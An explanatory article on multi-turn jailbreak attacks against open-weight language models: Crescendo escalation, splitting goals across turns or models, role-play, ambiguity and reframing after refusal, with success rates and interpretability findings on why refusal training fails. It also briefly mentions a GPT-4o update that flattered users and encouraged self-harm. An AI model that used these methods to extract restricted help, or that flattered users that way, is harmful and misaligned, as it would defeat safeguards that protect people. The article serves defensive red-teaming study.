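# Multi-step prompt attacks on open-weight language models: how they work, how to test for them, and what the results mean for release

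## Open-weight models, their safeguards and who can attack them

In a multi-step prompt attack, someone tries to get harmful help from a language model by spreading the request over several messages, so that no single message looks alarming. As a harmless example, suppose a developer has taught a chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. The chatbot refuses when a reader asks who the murderer is, but it may well give the name if the reader asks for the list of suspects, then for each suspect's alibi, then for the alibi that collapses in the last chapter. Such attacks work on many kinds of model, but they raise special questions for models that anyone can download.

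### Weights, and what publishing them changes

A language model is, in practice, a large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that computes with them. Training sets the weights, which determine what text the model produces for a given input. The larger of the two models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion weights, stored in a file of about 61 gigabytes, and runs on a single data-centre chip. The smaller one runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

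Anyone may download those two files, so gpt-oss is a pair of open-weight models. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and outsiders can reach it only through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send it requests. "Open-weight" is a looser label than "open source". Most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An attacker hardly needs the code and data, since the weights are enough to run and alter the model.

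Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, identifies the download as the important dividing point, because afterwards a developer can no longer update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same for downloaded copies of the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which was drawing more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

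A released model can be partly recalled. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where most people get their models, can delete a file, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misuse, but copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere remain. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and products built on the old version keep its flaws. Many copies exist; Cisco, the networking company, put total downloads of leading American, Chinese and European open-weight models at around 400 million as of August 2025.

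Developers also can't monitor how a model is used once people run it on their own computers. A developer that hosts the model itself can notice an account asking for the same dangerous thing in many different ways. Some developers now decide separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, requires a different approval for each, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026).

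### Safeguards inside the weights and around the model

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are built into the weights. The main one is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Before giving gpt-oss this training, OpenAI filtered hazardous material, especially on biological weapons, out of the text the model learned from. Other safeguards, usually called guardrails, sit outside the weights. They include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, conversation monitors, identity checks and account bans.

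The distinction decides what survives a download.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What happens after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | In the weights | Stays, though a user can supply the missing information in a prompt |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Stays until someone alters the weights |
| Filters on messages | Around the model | Gone unless the new operator installs them |
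| Monitoring and account bans | Around the model | Possible only where an operator runs a service with accounts |
| Withdrawal or forced update | Around the model | Gone |

Some developers publish filters alongside their weights, but Casper and colleagues say anyone with access to the model can easily disable them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, considers system-level and access safeguards largely infeasible once weights are public.

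Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. This is slightly too strong, since they also describe filtering training data as unusually durable. Nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. But filtering only limits what a model knows, so refusal training is the mitigation that remains for getting it to decline requests it is able to fulfil.

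Safety training is also fragile under fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. Fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken it by accident. A company that adapts a downloaded model to its own customer-service records may therefore end up with a model that refuses less than the original.

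So the deployer, whoever runs the model in a product for others, has to add the missing safeguards. OpenAI tells developers that some of them will need extra safeguards to match those in its own products. Other model makers promise less. *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a Cisco study (Chang, Conley et al., 2025), quotes Mistral's statement that its Large-2 model has no moderation mechanisms, and Meta's that developers are "in the driver seat" on safety for their own uses. Two products built on the same downloaded model can therefore differ a great deal in how hard they are to attack.

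### Turns and conversation history

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. A single-turn attack is a jailbreak attempt made in one message, and a multi-turn attack is spread over several turns of the same conversation. "Multi-step attack" is a broader term that also covers attacks in which the attacker splits a goal across separate conversations.

These attacks depend on how chat software passes a conversation to the model. A model has no memory between turns, so each time the user sends a message, the software gives it the whole conversation so far, and the model generates the text that comes next. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that every request contains the full history. In its examples, a request containing only a greeting is 12 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and one containing the greeting,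 the model's reply and a follow-up question is 30. Anthropic is also testing an option to store the history on its servers, which changes only where the history is kept.

Downloaded models work the same way. Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Chat Templates for Text LLMs* describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant". A small program called a chat template joins the messages into one sequence, with markers to show who is speaking, and the model continues it.

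Since the conversation history is part of the input, every earlier message and reply affects the next reply. An attacker can use the first few turns to set up a later request. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes a well-known multi-turn attack and notes that it is not effective against systems that keep no history.

Whoever assembles the list of messages controls what is in it. Anthropic's guide mentions that the earlier "assistant" messages need not have come from the model. Someone running the model at home can therefore write both sides of the conversation, whereas the user of an ordinary chat window can only add to the end of a list that the product keeps.

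The conversation history can also be incomplete. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI instructs developers who use gpt-oss to remove the reasoning of past turns from the history. The model's input then contains its earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them, including any warning about where the conversation was heading.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and success rates

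A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. People often wrongly use the term interchangeably with "prompt injection". *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt-injection techniques, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, which is to get past the model's safety training, and a prompt injection by its mechanism, in which untrusted text overrides instructions the model should follow.

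David C gives the standard example of prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and one applicant hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. The victim is the recruiter, who is the model's user, and the output is not the kind of harmful content that refusal training covers. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is typically the adversary (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026).

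The two overlap when a user types something that overrides the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer places ahead of the conversation, but a model can be good at resisting one and mediocre at resisting the other. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b and its closed model o4-mini performed about equally well on known jailbreaks, giving safe replies in roughly 98 to 99% of cases. In a test where a user message tried to make the model say "access granted" against the system prompt's orders, gpt-oss-120b resisted 78% of the time and o4-mini 92%. OpenAI concluded that a deployer may get less protection from a carefully written system prompt with gpt-oss than OpenAI gets with o4-mini. This matters because a system prompt is the cheapest guardrail and probably the first one a small deployer will try.

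The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, or ASR: the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person or another language model. In automated tests a language model often writes the attacking messages as well, and is then the attacker model. "Attempts" and "goals" can give very different numbers. Say a tester takes 10 harmful goals and tries each 5 times, and 12 of the 50 attempts succeed, spread over 6 of the goals:

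- Counting attempts: 12 out of 50, an ASR of 24%.
- Counting goals: 6 out of 10, an ASR of 60%.

Both are correct. The gap is just as wide in published work. Russinovich and Salem report an average ASR of 56.2% for their automated attack on GPT-4, and a "binary" ASR of 98%, meaning that the attack eventually succeeded on 49 of 50 tasks. The second figure depends heavily on the attempt budget, which is the number of turns, retries and restarts that the test allows. ASR also depends on the judge's criteria, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without both details. Chang and colleagues, for example, count a model as having failed if it reveals a confidential system prompt, which by the definitions above is closer to injection than to jailbreaking.

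### The two attackers

A chat-only attacker is a customer or visitor using someone else's product. They can only send messages, read replies, rephrase, and start new conversations. The deployer controls the system prompt, the filters and the conversation history, and can close the attacker's account.

The weight-holder has downloaded the model and controls how it runs. This attacker can leave out the filters, rewrite the system prompt, change settings such as the randomness of the model's replies, write the start of a reply for the model to continue, and retry for hours without being monitored. Most importantly, the weight-holder can change the model itself by fine-tuning it or editing the weights directly.

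People who have a model's weights vary widely in skill. Tse and colleagues distinguish four levels: ordinary users who run the model unmodified and rely on published jailbreaks; skilled developers with one machine and free fine-tuning tools; professional teams; and groups with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. Less skilled users don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, though, because one competent person can do it and post the result for everyone else. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site held more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

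Programmers who pay for API access to a closed model fall in between. They can often write the system prompt and invent the model's past replies, and some model developers also sell fine-tuning, but the developer still runs the model and can cut a customer off.

Conversational attacks matter mainly for users who can only chat with a model, because they have no other way to get past its safeguards. Someone who holds the weights can instead fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. This is usually more thorough because it only has to be done once, whereas a conversational attack has to succeed again for each new request. But the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power to fine-tune, so prompting may remain easier for a weight-holder with modest resources. Prompting can also be convenient. When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three rival open-weight models on questions about biological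 threats, it fine-tuned its own model to remove the refusals and used jailbreak prompts on the other three.

Open weights can also help an attacker who has only chat access to a product built on the model. The attacker can download the same model, practise on it privately for as long as necessary, and use only the finished conversation on the product. The deployer's monitors never see the failed attempts, which are often the most suspicious part. The deployer's guardrails may still stop the attack, because the attacker cannot practise against them privately.

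For a deployer, a high multi-turn attack success rate (ASR) on a downloaded model is a warning about what customers could get out of it before any guardrails are added. The same rate underestimates what a determined person who has the weights could extract.

### From single messages to conversations

Early safety testing centred on single messages. A tester sent a harmful request, perhaps wrapped in a trick, and checked whether the model refused. Russinovich and Salem observed that most defences had the same focus when they developed Crescendo, which first circulated in 2024. Their experiments, and others from that year on, showed that a model could pass such tests and still comply with harmful requests over the course of a conversation. Developers' own tests have also moved towards conversations. By August 2025 OpenAI's models were scoring close to perfect on its standard set of disallowed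 requests, so the company introduced a harder set of "highly multi-turn" conversations modelled on real use. On requests for help with non-violent wrongdoing, gpt-oss-120b had a perfect score on the old set and 69% on the new one. The new conversations are also less straightforward in other ways, so the extra turns may not explain the whole drop. Three months later Chang and colleagues reported that eight open-weight models had an average ASR of 13% for single-turn attacks and 64% for multi-turn ones.

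## The main forms of multi-step attack

Cisco's multi-turn tests use five families of attack: incremental escalation, splitting a goal into parts and reassembling them, role-play, contextual ambiguity, and reframing after a refusal. Chang and colleagues gave an attacker model 96 harmful goals to pursue with these strategies. It wrote each message based on the previous reply, in conversations that averaged 5 to 10 turns. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) applied the same five families to 15 closed models.

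The families are easiest to tell apart using a single example. Suppose a publisher runs an assistant for booksellers. Its system prompt contains the full text of an unpublished detective novel and an instruction to discuss the book but never reveal the ending. In the novel, a rich widow's doctor poisons her, and the other suspects are her nephew, her gardener and her sister. If a bookseller asks directly who the murderer is, the assistant declines. Getting it to answer would not be a jailbreak in the strict sense, because the rule comes from the system prompt rather than refusal training, but the conversations take the same course.

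### Incremental escalation and Crescendo

An escalating conversation starts with a general question and becomes more specific, with each request building on the last reply. The bookseller asks what the novel is about, and the assistant mentions betrayal among its themes. She asks how the final chapters treat betrayal, then which character shows it best. When she asks for a fuller description of that character, the assistant's reply exposes the doctor.

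This works against a safeguard that relies on finding a harmful goal in the user's message. The bookseller never typed "murderer" or "doctor". The assistant brought up the doctor, and the bookseller's last message only asked for more about him. A defender therefore has to read the replies as well as the requests, and look for a steady narrowing towards the restricted subject, particularly when the user refers to the sensitive part only as "it" or "that".

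Crescendo, developed by the Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), is the best-known attack of this kind. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, they compared it to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. They first carried it out by hand on ten forbidden tasks and seven models, with no more than four attempts at each task. It worked in 69 of the 70 combinations. In two of the 69, both on Google's Gemini Pro, a filter in the chat service caught the finished text, and they confirmed the result through an API without the filter.

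A small experiment on Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, shows how much the earlier turns matter. To get a paragraph containing a swear word, the researchers asked for a short history of English profanity, then a short history of the word, then a paragraph using "it". They estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", as in "I cannot".

| Requests before the last one | How the last request refers to the word | Compliance |
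|---|---|---|
| Both histories | "it" | 99.9% |
| History of the word only | "it" | 17.3% |
| Both histories | "the f-word" | under 1% |

The build-up alone was not enough. The final request also had to rely on text the model had already written. Results from one task on one model are weak evidence for a general rule, but the differences are very large.

The researchers then automated the attack, using GPT-4 as the attacker model. The automated version did even better against Gemini Pro than against GPT-4, succeeding at least once on all 50 tasks and in 82.6% of individual attempts. Before publishing, the researchers gave OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic three months to respond. SC Media reported that Microsoft had added a filter that checks the pattern of a whole conversation.

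Crescendo still works on models newer than those in the 2024 experiments. In November 2025, Chang and colleagues reported that it succeeded more than 80% of the time against four of their eight open-weight models. Rates on newer closed models are lower than in 2024. *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2026) reports Crescendo success rates over 12 tasks ranging from 17% on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini to 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. These tasks differ from the 2024 ones, so the drop is not an exact measure of improvement. Conley and Chang found that Crescendo was the least successful of the five families against closed models.

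### Splitting a goal into parts

An attacker can also ask for the pieces of an answer separately and then have the model put them together. The bookseller asks who visited the widow on her last day, what the gardener saw from the greenhouse, when the nephew's train arrived and where the sister had lunch. Each is a fair question about the plot. She then asks the assistant to combine its answers into a timeline, which shows that only one person could have poisoned the tea.

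These questions can come in any order, and none has to be more sensitive than the one before, so a monitor that looks for rising risk may detect nothing until the timeline appears. It is a mistake to assume that answers which are harmless separately are harmless together. In a single conversation, a defender can look for the request to merge earlier answers and judge the merged reply as if the user had asked for it all at once.

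In a real case close to the novel, Cisco (2025) researchers broke down requests for newspaper articles and got popular chatbots to reproduce full *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal* articles for less than a penny each.

### Role-play

In the role-play version, the bookseller asks the assistant to play the novel's detective and rehearse the speech in which he names the killer to the assembled suspects. A safeguard that treats a character's words as harmless fiction will let the speech through, although it gives away the novel's real ending even if its wording is new.

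Ordinary users often try role-play. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a study of jailbreak tactics in real conversations, lists "role play" and "fictional character" among the most common themes. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested ten models and found that those that had resisted direct attacks often complied when the attacker model asked for a scene from a political drama. Role-play was also the most successful of the five attack families against the closed models Conley and Chang tested.

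A persona is a poor warning sign on its own, because people often use chatbots to write stories and practise job interviews. A more useful test is whether the text would be acceptable as a plain answer with the character removed. Requests for more precision than the scene needs, such as page references in a detective's speech, are also suspicious.

### Contextual ambiguity

Here the attacker never states the goal and uses wording that could mean several things. VentureBeat, a technology news site, describes this family as vague framing that confuses safety classifiers. The bookseller says she is planning for a sequel and asks which of the four suspects will be free to appear in it. She might be asking about the author's plans or about who goes to prison.

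A safeguard that checks each message separately lacks the context to classify a vague question reliably, and it will usually label the question harmless because most vague questions are. Attackers can also introduce ambiguity during the conversation. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a technique that builds a scenario around harmful keywords and replaces them with milder terms, so that later messages contain little that a word filter would catch.

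The sign of this attack is a vague question that gets a precise answer on a restricted subject, so detecting it again means checking the reply. The assistant can also ask what the user means. This delays an innocent bookseller by a few seconds, but someone trying to get the ending has to state that goal or make up a story, and either response gives the deployer more information.

### Reframing after a refusal

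In this family of attacks, the user repeats a refused request with a new justification each time. When the assistant won't name the murderer, the bookseller says she is writing a content warning for anxious readers. If that fails, she says she is interviewing the author and doesn't want to say anything awkward, and then that she has read a proof copy and only wants to check her memory. *WildTeaming at Scale* calls one common version the "false professional pretext".

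This attack works because the safeguard evaluates each request separately and the model cannot check the reasons it is given. An attacker can therefore keep supplying new reasons until one works. This should leave the clearest trace of any attack family, since refusals followed by the same request with a new excuse are easy to count.

But the refusals may no longer be in the conversation. In their manual tests, Russinovich and colleagues edited refused messages and sent them again, which some chat products allow. Their automated version deleted refused questions from the model's history, up to ten times in a run, so the model's input contained no record of the refusals. The deletions mattered most for difficult tasks. Without them, the attack still got political misinformation from GPT-4 every time, but it struggled to get an extremist manifesto, and extra turns only partly made up for the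 difference. Deployers should keep edited and deleted messages in their logs so that they can count those refusals.

### How the families overlap

Real attacks often belong to more than one family. ActorAttack, an automated attack, fits two descriptions. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes it as building a network of fictional characters connected to the goal, approaching the goal through them, and holding back anything harmful until late in the conversation. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes it as splitting a goal into harmless sub-questions.

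Other researchers classify these attacks differently. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) sorts human testers' attacks by tactic. One tactic, a series of turns that look harmless alone but add up to a harmful request, covers both escalation and splitting. *SoK* counts seven tactics in this scheme and points out that the other six concern how a message is constructed, not how the conversation develops. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks, lists 5,796 under "multi-turn escalation" and 538 under manipulation of the output format. *CivicShield* (2026) has eight families. It separates Crescendo from Chain of Attack, in which each answer establishes a fact that makes the next question seem to follow logically. Working through the suspects' alibis one by one would be an example.

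This overlap limits what we can conclude from success rates by family. Cisco's tests classify each attack by its intended strategy, but an attacker model using escalation may well invent a character along the way. A small difference in success rates between two families is therefore weak evidence about which safeguard failed.

### Splitting a goal across conversations or models

An attack within one conversation leaves a record that someone could read from start to finish, but an attacker can avoid leaving one by spreading the parts over separate conversations, accounts or models. The bookseller asks the publisher's assistant about the widow's visitors on Monday, and about the gardener in a new conversation on Tuesday. She gets the rest from the audiobook company's assistant and works out the timeline on paper, so neither company has a conversation in which she asked for the ending or received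 it.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes the process in three steps. The attacker divides a task X into sub-tasks X₁, …, Xₙ that look harmless, collects an answer Yᵢ to each one from the target model, and combines the answers into a solution to X. The attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, because the target model never receives a request it would refuse. In one arrangement, a weaker model divides the task and combines the answers, while a stronger one answers the sub-tasks.

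Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, give a more general definition. The attacker has a set of models, M. Before step n, the attacker has a transcript

τ = {(m₁, x₁, o₁), …, (mₙ₋₁, xₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁)},

in which each entry records a model, the prompt it received and its output. The attacker uses the transcript to choose the next model and prompt, and wins if an output meets the harmful goal within a fixed number of steps. If M contains only one model, this is the familiar case of misusing that model. If it contains several, each may see only its own share of τ, and the attacker alone has all of it.

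Their first experiment concerned computer code with a deliberate security flaw. It covered 300 cases, from 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. A closed Claude 3 model wrote a sound program, with no mention of the flaw, and a weaker open-weight model then edited the flaw in. GPT-4 judged whether the resulting program worked and contained the flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of cases. When each model worked alone from a single prompt, Llama succeeded in 2% of cases and Opus in none.

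Jones and colleagues also had each model do both halves of the split task itself. Llama's success rate rose only to 3.3% and Opus's stayed at zero, so splitting the task hardly helped on its own. The gain came from combining a model that could write the program with one that would add the flaw. It was smaller when the open-weight model already succeeded fairly often. Mixtral 8x7B went from 25% alone to 31% with Opus. The problems were written by models and no security expert checked the results, but the scoring alone is unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%. Jones and colleagues conclude that testing models one at a time is not enough, and that any new release can create risks in combination with existing models.

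Attack success rate is a poor measure of these attacks, because a model that answers an innocent question has not failed in the usual sense. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) divided each of 600 harmful goals into five neutrally worded questions. Four language models then compared the combined answers from two target models and chose the set that gave more practical help towards the original goal. This method ranks the targets by how useful they are to an attacker, rather than by whether they refused.

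Filters have the same difficulty. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tests agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on 253 harmful tasks that divide into six sub-tasks on average. The researchers showed each sub-task by itself to three guard models, which are trained to flag harmful content, and the guards labelled about 97% of them harmless. The researchers had designed the sub-tasks to look harmless, so these labels were mostly right given what the guards were shown, and the figure is a check on the design rather than an error rate for filters in general.

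A deployer with user accounts can look for related questions across one person's conversations. That becomes much harder if the attacker uses several accounts or several companies' services, and impossible if the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

### From hand-written to automated attacks

People wrote many of the early multi-turn attacks by hand, choosing each message after reading the last reply. Increasingly, models write the messages instead. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* describes X-Teaming, a 2025 method from Rahman and colleagues in which several models work together to plan a conversation and then carry it out turn by turn. *SEMA*, a 2026 paper, trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning (scored trial and error) without giving it any existing attack strategies to copy. With one attempt per goal, the attacker succeeded 80.1% of the time on average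 across three target models. Part of the training score rewards keeping to the original goal, because automated attackers tend to drift from it over several turns.

The SEMA attacker also doesn't depend on the target's replies, so someone could prepare a conversation in advance and send it to many products. Crescendo does build on the replies, but when Russinovich and colleagues took questions that had worked on one model and sent them unchanged to another, most tasks still succeeded some of the time. Conversations tailored to the target worked better.

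## Why a model that refuses one request gives way over several

Everything a model has written so far becomes part of its next input. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, express this as a formula:

Aₙ = LLM(Context | P₁, A₁, …, Pₙ₋₁, Aₙ₋₁, Pₙ)

Each P is a user message and each A is a reply. "Context" is fixed material such as the system prompt, and the bar means the software joins everything into one input. The latest message, Pₙ, is only the last item in that input. If the bookseller opens a conversation with "And how did he manage it?", the assistant can only ask whom she means. After several turns about the doctor, the assistant may answer the same question with an account of the poisoned tea. Asking whether a model refuses a particular message therefore makes little sense without also asking what came before it.

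This explains how the same message can have two outcomes, but not why refusal training works worse over several turns than on blunt requests. It might be expected to work better, because by the last turn the model's input contains much more evidence of the user's goal than most single messages would. Someone reading the bookseller's conversation from the top would probably notice where it was heading.

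### The same harmful reply, with more and less history

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They ran Crescendo, the escalation attack, against Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and against a copy that Zou and colleagues had hardened in 2024 with a method called circuit breakers.

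Circuit breakers act on a model's internal representations. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in this model), and similar content tends to produce similar lists. Zou and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmful requests and replies, and kept an unaltered copy for comparison. The training minimised

ReLU(cos(h, h′)),

where h is the original model's representation of a harmful text and h′ is the new model's. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training therefore turns the new representation away from the old one until the two are at right angles, which disrupts the model's ability to continue the text. A second part of the training keeps the representations of ordinary text as they were. When Bullwinkel and colleagues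 asked the hardened model outright for a blog post promoting self-harm, it produced a few words and then collapsed into repeated gibberish.

In principle, circuit breakers are a good defence against indirect attacks. Refusal training mostly teaches a model to recognise a bad request, while circuit breakers respond to harmful text as the model writes it, so how the user led the model there shouldn't matter. In Zou and colleagues' tests, single-turn attacks that the training had not covered succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average.

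Bullwinkel and colleagues chose ten harmful goals that the models refused when asked directly. An attacker model then made 20 attempts at each goal, with up to ten turns per attempt and up to ten chances to take back a message the model had refused. This attack, called Crescendo, succeeded in 64.2% of attempts on the original model and 54.2% on the hardened one.

Results varied a lot between goals. Hardening cut success on a manual for an incendiary weapon from 55.6% to 7.1%, but made almost no difference to a drug recipe (23.5% and 23.1%), and success on a firearm conversion rose from 52.9% to 62.5%. These figures are noisy, and some attempts must have been left out of the count, since 20 attempts can only give multiples of 5%. The 3.8% comes from another team's tests, which used different attacks, so the comparison with 54.2% is rough. Still, noise and differences in method are unlikely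 to explain a gap of 50 points.

To find out why the hardening failed, the researchers looked at the model's internal states. They didn't always agree with the automated judge about which attacks had succeeded, so they carried out five attacks by hand and studied those. For each version of the model, they trained a classifier (a small neural network) to tell harmful from harmless text using only the model's representation of a token. They used 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges for training. On held-out examples, the classifiers were right 99.7% of the time for the original model and 99.9% for the hardened one.

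Next, they took the final harmful reply from each of the five conversations and fed it back to the model with different amounts of history. They started with only the last request and the reply, then included the last two turns, and so on up to the full conversation. The wording of the reply stayed the same, so any change in its classification had to come from the history.

As the conversation history grew, the classifiers tended to mark a smaller share of the reply's tokens as harmful in both versions of the model. The sharpest drop usually came when the history went from one turn to two. When the researchers replaced the history with a blunt statement of the goal, the share of tokens marked harmful rose again in every case.

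Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model complies because no message in a Crescendo conversation is explicitly harmful, so the model's internal state stays in the region it occupies for harmless text. On this account, the model has all the context it needs for a harmful reply by the last turn but still represents that reply as harmless. This would also explain why the circuit breakers failed. Zou and colleagues trained them on harmful text in single-turn exchanges, and the same text may not trigger them if the model represents it differently after a conversation.

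The evidence for such a general explanation is thin. It comes from five conversations, all successful attacks, using one attack method on one 8-billion-weight model and its hardened copy. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that the classifiers may be detecting some difference other than harm. This is a serious concern because the classifiers were trained only on single-turn text, and the largest drop usually came when the input stopped being single-turn. The researchers did not test the harmful reply after an unrelated chat, so any conversation history might have lowered the reading. The classifiers' near-perfect accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the held-out examples were also single-turn.

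### Turns or accumulated context?

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two further tests on the same conversations to see which part of the history was responsible. In the first, they pasted the entire conversation, including the model's earlier replies, into one user message. The share of the final reply that the classifiers marked as harmful was almost the same as with real turns, and the pasted version still got a harmful answer in four of the five cases. The exception was the firearm conversation, which had also been the exception to the sharp drop from one turn to two. So the markers that separate speakers made almost no difference.

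*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) may explain why a model that refuses one request gives way over several. The paper measures how a model internally represents who is speaking, using a harmless conversation about growing tomatoes. Text that sounded like an assistant produced much the same internal role signal with or without the assistant's markers. When a passage's style conflicted with its markers, the signal followed the style. If other models behave the same way, they would treat a pasted reply that sounds like their own much as if they had written it.

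In the second test, the researchers kept the turns but hid the model's earlier replies so that they could not influence its representation of the last reply. In some conversations, the share of tokens marked harmful rose, which suggests that the earlier replies had been helping the attack. In others, it barely changed, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages contributed most to the attack in those cases.

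Ha and colleagues tested condensed conversations on a much larger scale. They started from 537 successful jailbreak conversations written by human testers and published with *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They rewrote the user's messages from each conversation as a single prompt, without the model's replies, in three formats: a bulleted list, a numbered list and something resembling computer code. GPT-4o scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and they counted a score of at least 0.25 as a success.

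| Target model | Original conversation | Bulleted | Numbered | Code-like | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |

The headline finding, that single prompts beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points, comes from the last column. That column compares the most harmful of three answers for each goal with a single run of the conversation, so part of the gain comes from the extra attempts. The individual formats are a fairer comparison. Six of the twelve did better than the conversation, one of them by only 0.1 points, and six did worse, with changes ranging from a fall of 7.8 points to a rise of 14.3. An attacker therefore loses surprisingly little by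 condensing a conversation into one prompt, but can't rely on it to improve the attack.

Condensed prompts also tended to get milder answers. The share of answers with the maximum harmfulness score fell in ten of the twelve comparisons. With GPT-4o mini and the bulleted format, it fell from 31.7% to 15.6%. So a condensed prompt gets past the refusal about as often, but is less likely to get everything the attacker wanted.

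There is also a bias in the other direction. The human testers had written their messages in response to other models' replies, and replaying those messages to a new model removes the main advantage of a real conversation, the attacker's ability to adapt. Some tactics also depended on real turns. For example, telling the model to continue from its own refusal worked less well in a condensed prompt, which contains no earlier refusal.

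Together, the two studies suggest that accumulated context matters more than separate turns. But a condensed prompt still works partly like a conversation. Ha and colleagues instruct the model to answer every question in order, so when it reaches the last question, its earlier answers are already part of its input. Condensing removes the turn boundaries and the attacker's chance to react, but context still builds up within the single reply.

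*MultiBreak* gives some evidence that extra turns themselves help an attack succeed, but its comparison is flawed. Its conversations run from two to six turns, and their advantage over single-turn attacks grew with the number of turns. The attacker's ability to adapt can't explain this, because the attack messages are scripted in advance. However, a different attack generator wrote the single-turn prompts, and the collection groups its conversations by the number of turns they needed to succeed. The goals in the six-turn group may therefore differ from those in the two-turn group in ways unrelated to length.

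Real turns also give attackers practical advantages that reveal little about the model itself. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that when one multi-turn method beats another, the cause may be better-written messages, better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or a larger search budget. When researchers held more of these factors constant, the benefit of extra turns could be small. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which trained attackers against models that use software tools, the peak success rate on the hardest tasks was 73.1% for attackers limited to one turn and 77.4% for those allowed three.

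### Does the model register the harm?

Bullwinkel and colleagues' explanation implies that the harm becomes less visible inside the model as the conversation goes on. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It is a broader study, covering three attacks (Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming) on three open-weight models from different developers: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

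The researchers looked for a "direction" for harmfulness in a model's representations. They averaged the representations at the end of harmful prompts, did the same for harmless prompts on matching topics, and subtracted one average from the other. Matching the topics was meant to keep the direction from reflecting a prompt's subject instead of its harmfulness. They then checked how well the direction separated 50 new harmful goals from 50 new harmless ones at different stages of a conversation. Separation was weak in the early turns and much stronger later, particularly for Crescendo and ActorAttack. It was generally strongest when the model had the full conversation, and it weakened when the researchers removed the history or compressed the conversation into one message.

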